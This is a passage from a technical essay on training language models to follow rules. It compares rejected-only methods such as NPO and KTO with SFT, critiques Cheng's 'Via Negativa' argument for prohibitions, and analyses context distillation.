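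This guard slows the damage but does not rule it out. Adam may also weaken the guard in a long run, because it eventually scales the gradients back up if they shrink on all the examples together. In a run of under a hundred updates, Adam's running average still includes the large early gradients, so the later steps get smaller.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns biographies of 200 fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. NPO produced more sensible text than reversed SFT and made it possible to forget half the data. But they got their best results by adding an SFT loss on the biographies the model was meant to keep. This gave the model good examples of other behaviour, though still no preferred answers to questions about the biographies to be forgotten.

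Training only on bad answers can move a model consistently towards particular alternatives. Wang and colleagues applied NPO to Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters for 70 updates, without any examples of answers the model should keep. At every checkpoint they measured, the updates pointed towards the answers the finished model gave. This effect weakened during training, so a longer run might not keep moving the model towards the same answers.

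When a behavioural constraint is trained with rejected answers only, the result depends on which answers the model is likely to give instead. Suppose it names one dose with probability 0.6, names another with probability 0.3 and refers the user to a pharmacist with probability 0.1. If training removes only the first dose and the other answers keep their relative odds, the model names the second dose 75 per cent of the time. If the last two probabilities were swapped, it would refer the user 75 per cent of the time. Rejected-only training works best when the model is already more likely to give an acceptable answer than the remaining bad ones.

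### Are prohibitions easier to learn?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that training should rely mainly on what people reject. A preference between two answers depends on context and on many qualities that affect each other, such as detail and tone. Cheng argues that prohibitions are independent of one another, easy to verify and stable across contexts. Each new prohibition rules out some possible answers, until almost all the remaining ones are acceptable.

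The paper contains no experiments, and its premises fit some rules better than others. A program can check whether an answer is valid JSON without judging its overall quality, but that is because the rule is precise, not because it is negative. The rule is just as discrete when stated positively, as "answer in JSON", and SFT can directly train a model to follow it.

Prohibitions can also depend on the setting and conflict with each other. Naming a dose may be wrong in a public chatbot but necessary in a hospital system. A rule against naming doses can also conflict with a rule against withholding urgent medical information.

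A rule such as "Do not name a dose" is easy to state, but countless sentences break it. Training on a rejected response directly lowers the probability of one such sentence and has to generalise to the others. Even a complete list of prohibitions can allow useless answers. A model that refers every question to a pharmacist or produces gibberish never names a dose. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training, and limits the main claim to areas such as safety and factual accuracy.

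The evidence Cheng cites also supports the argument less than it seems to. Cheng says that KTO succeeds partly because it gives bad examples more weight than good ones. But Ethayarajh and colleagues set KTO's two weights equal by default, and their recommended range slightly favours good examples. They suggest giving bad examples more weight only for tasks such as preventing toxicity. Cheng also cites NPO, which gave its best results when training included examples of what the model should retain, and Constitutional AI, which trains the model on rewritten answers before training it on preferences.

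Cheng's strongest example is Negative Sample Reinforcement, which penalises wrong solutions to maths problems without rewarding correct ones and reportedly matches standard reinforcement learning. This works only if the model already gives correct answers some probability. That condition is plausible for a refusal rule in a chat model that already refuses some requests, but less plausible for a new format that the model almost never produces.

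Cheng's argument is strongest on labelling, because it is often easier to judge whether an answer breaks the rule than to judge which of two answers is better. KTO can use these pass/fail labels, and so can SFT if the developer discards the answers that fail.

### The model's own answers under a written rule

A small model may follow a rule only when the rule is in its prompt. Context distillation uses the model's prompted answers as training data. The developer puts the rule in the system prompt, collects the model's answers, removes the rule from the prompts, and runs SFT on those answers. This method needs no rejected responses, and no human or larger model has to write the chosen ones.

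Write $c$ for the rule and $\pi_0$ for the starting model. If the answers are random samples, then apart from a constant, the average SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_0(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The goal of training is therefore to make the model behave without the rule in its prompt as it previously behaved with it. If the starting model refers 90 per cent of drug questions when it sees the rule and 20 per cent when it doesn't, the target is 90 per cent. Discarding answers that break the rule raises the target to 100 per cent. If the model can't follow the rule even when prompted, there may be too few good answers to train on.

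The same procedure can teach the model where the rule doesn't apply. When someone asks about train times, a model with the pharmacist rule in its prompt should answer normally, and that answer becomes a training target too. Including many such questions should reduce over-generalisation, provided the prompted model doesn't already apply the rule too broadly.

Evidence from small models is indirect. When Geng and colleagues ran SFT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers, its average score fell slightly and its IFEval score fell from 78.2 to 76.3, so training a model on its own answers can do harm. The experiment doesn't test whether SFT can install a rule, because the 50,000 prompts contained no added rule.

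Geng and colleagues generated those answers by always taking the most likely next token. This may have contributed, because training on such answers makes the model more certain of its first choice. With random samples and no rule, the average SFT gradient is zero at the start, for the same reason that the rejected half vanishes in online DPO. Random sampling should therefore disturb the rest of the model's behaviour less.

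SFT on a model's own answers can also reinforce faults in them, such as the strings of emojis that Zhang blamed for looping text. Checking only whether each answer follows the rule would miss these faults.

Bilibili had more encouraging results with refusals that its own model wrote under a changed system prompt. But Bilibili used them as chosen responses in DPO, so the result is stronger evidence for having the model write its own answers than for training without chosen/rejected pairs.

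Adding rejected responses to context distillation would be an easy way to test what contrast contributes. The developer could sample the current model's answers without the rule and use them as the rejected responses. If every sample counts as rejected, Pan and colleagues' theorem predicts roughly the same result as SFT with a penalty for drift. If only the samples that break the rule count, training also directly discourages breaking it. Comparing both versions with SFT on the same chosen answers would show whether discouraging violations directly helps.
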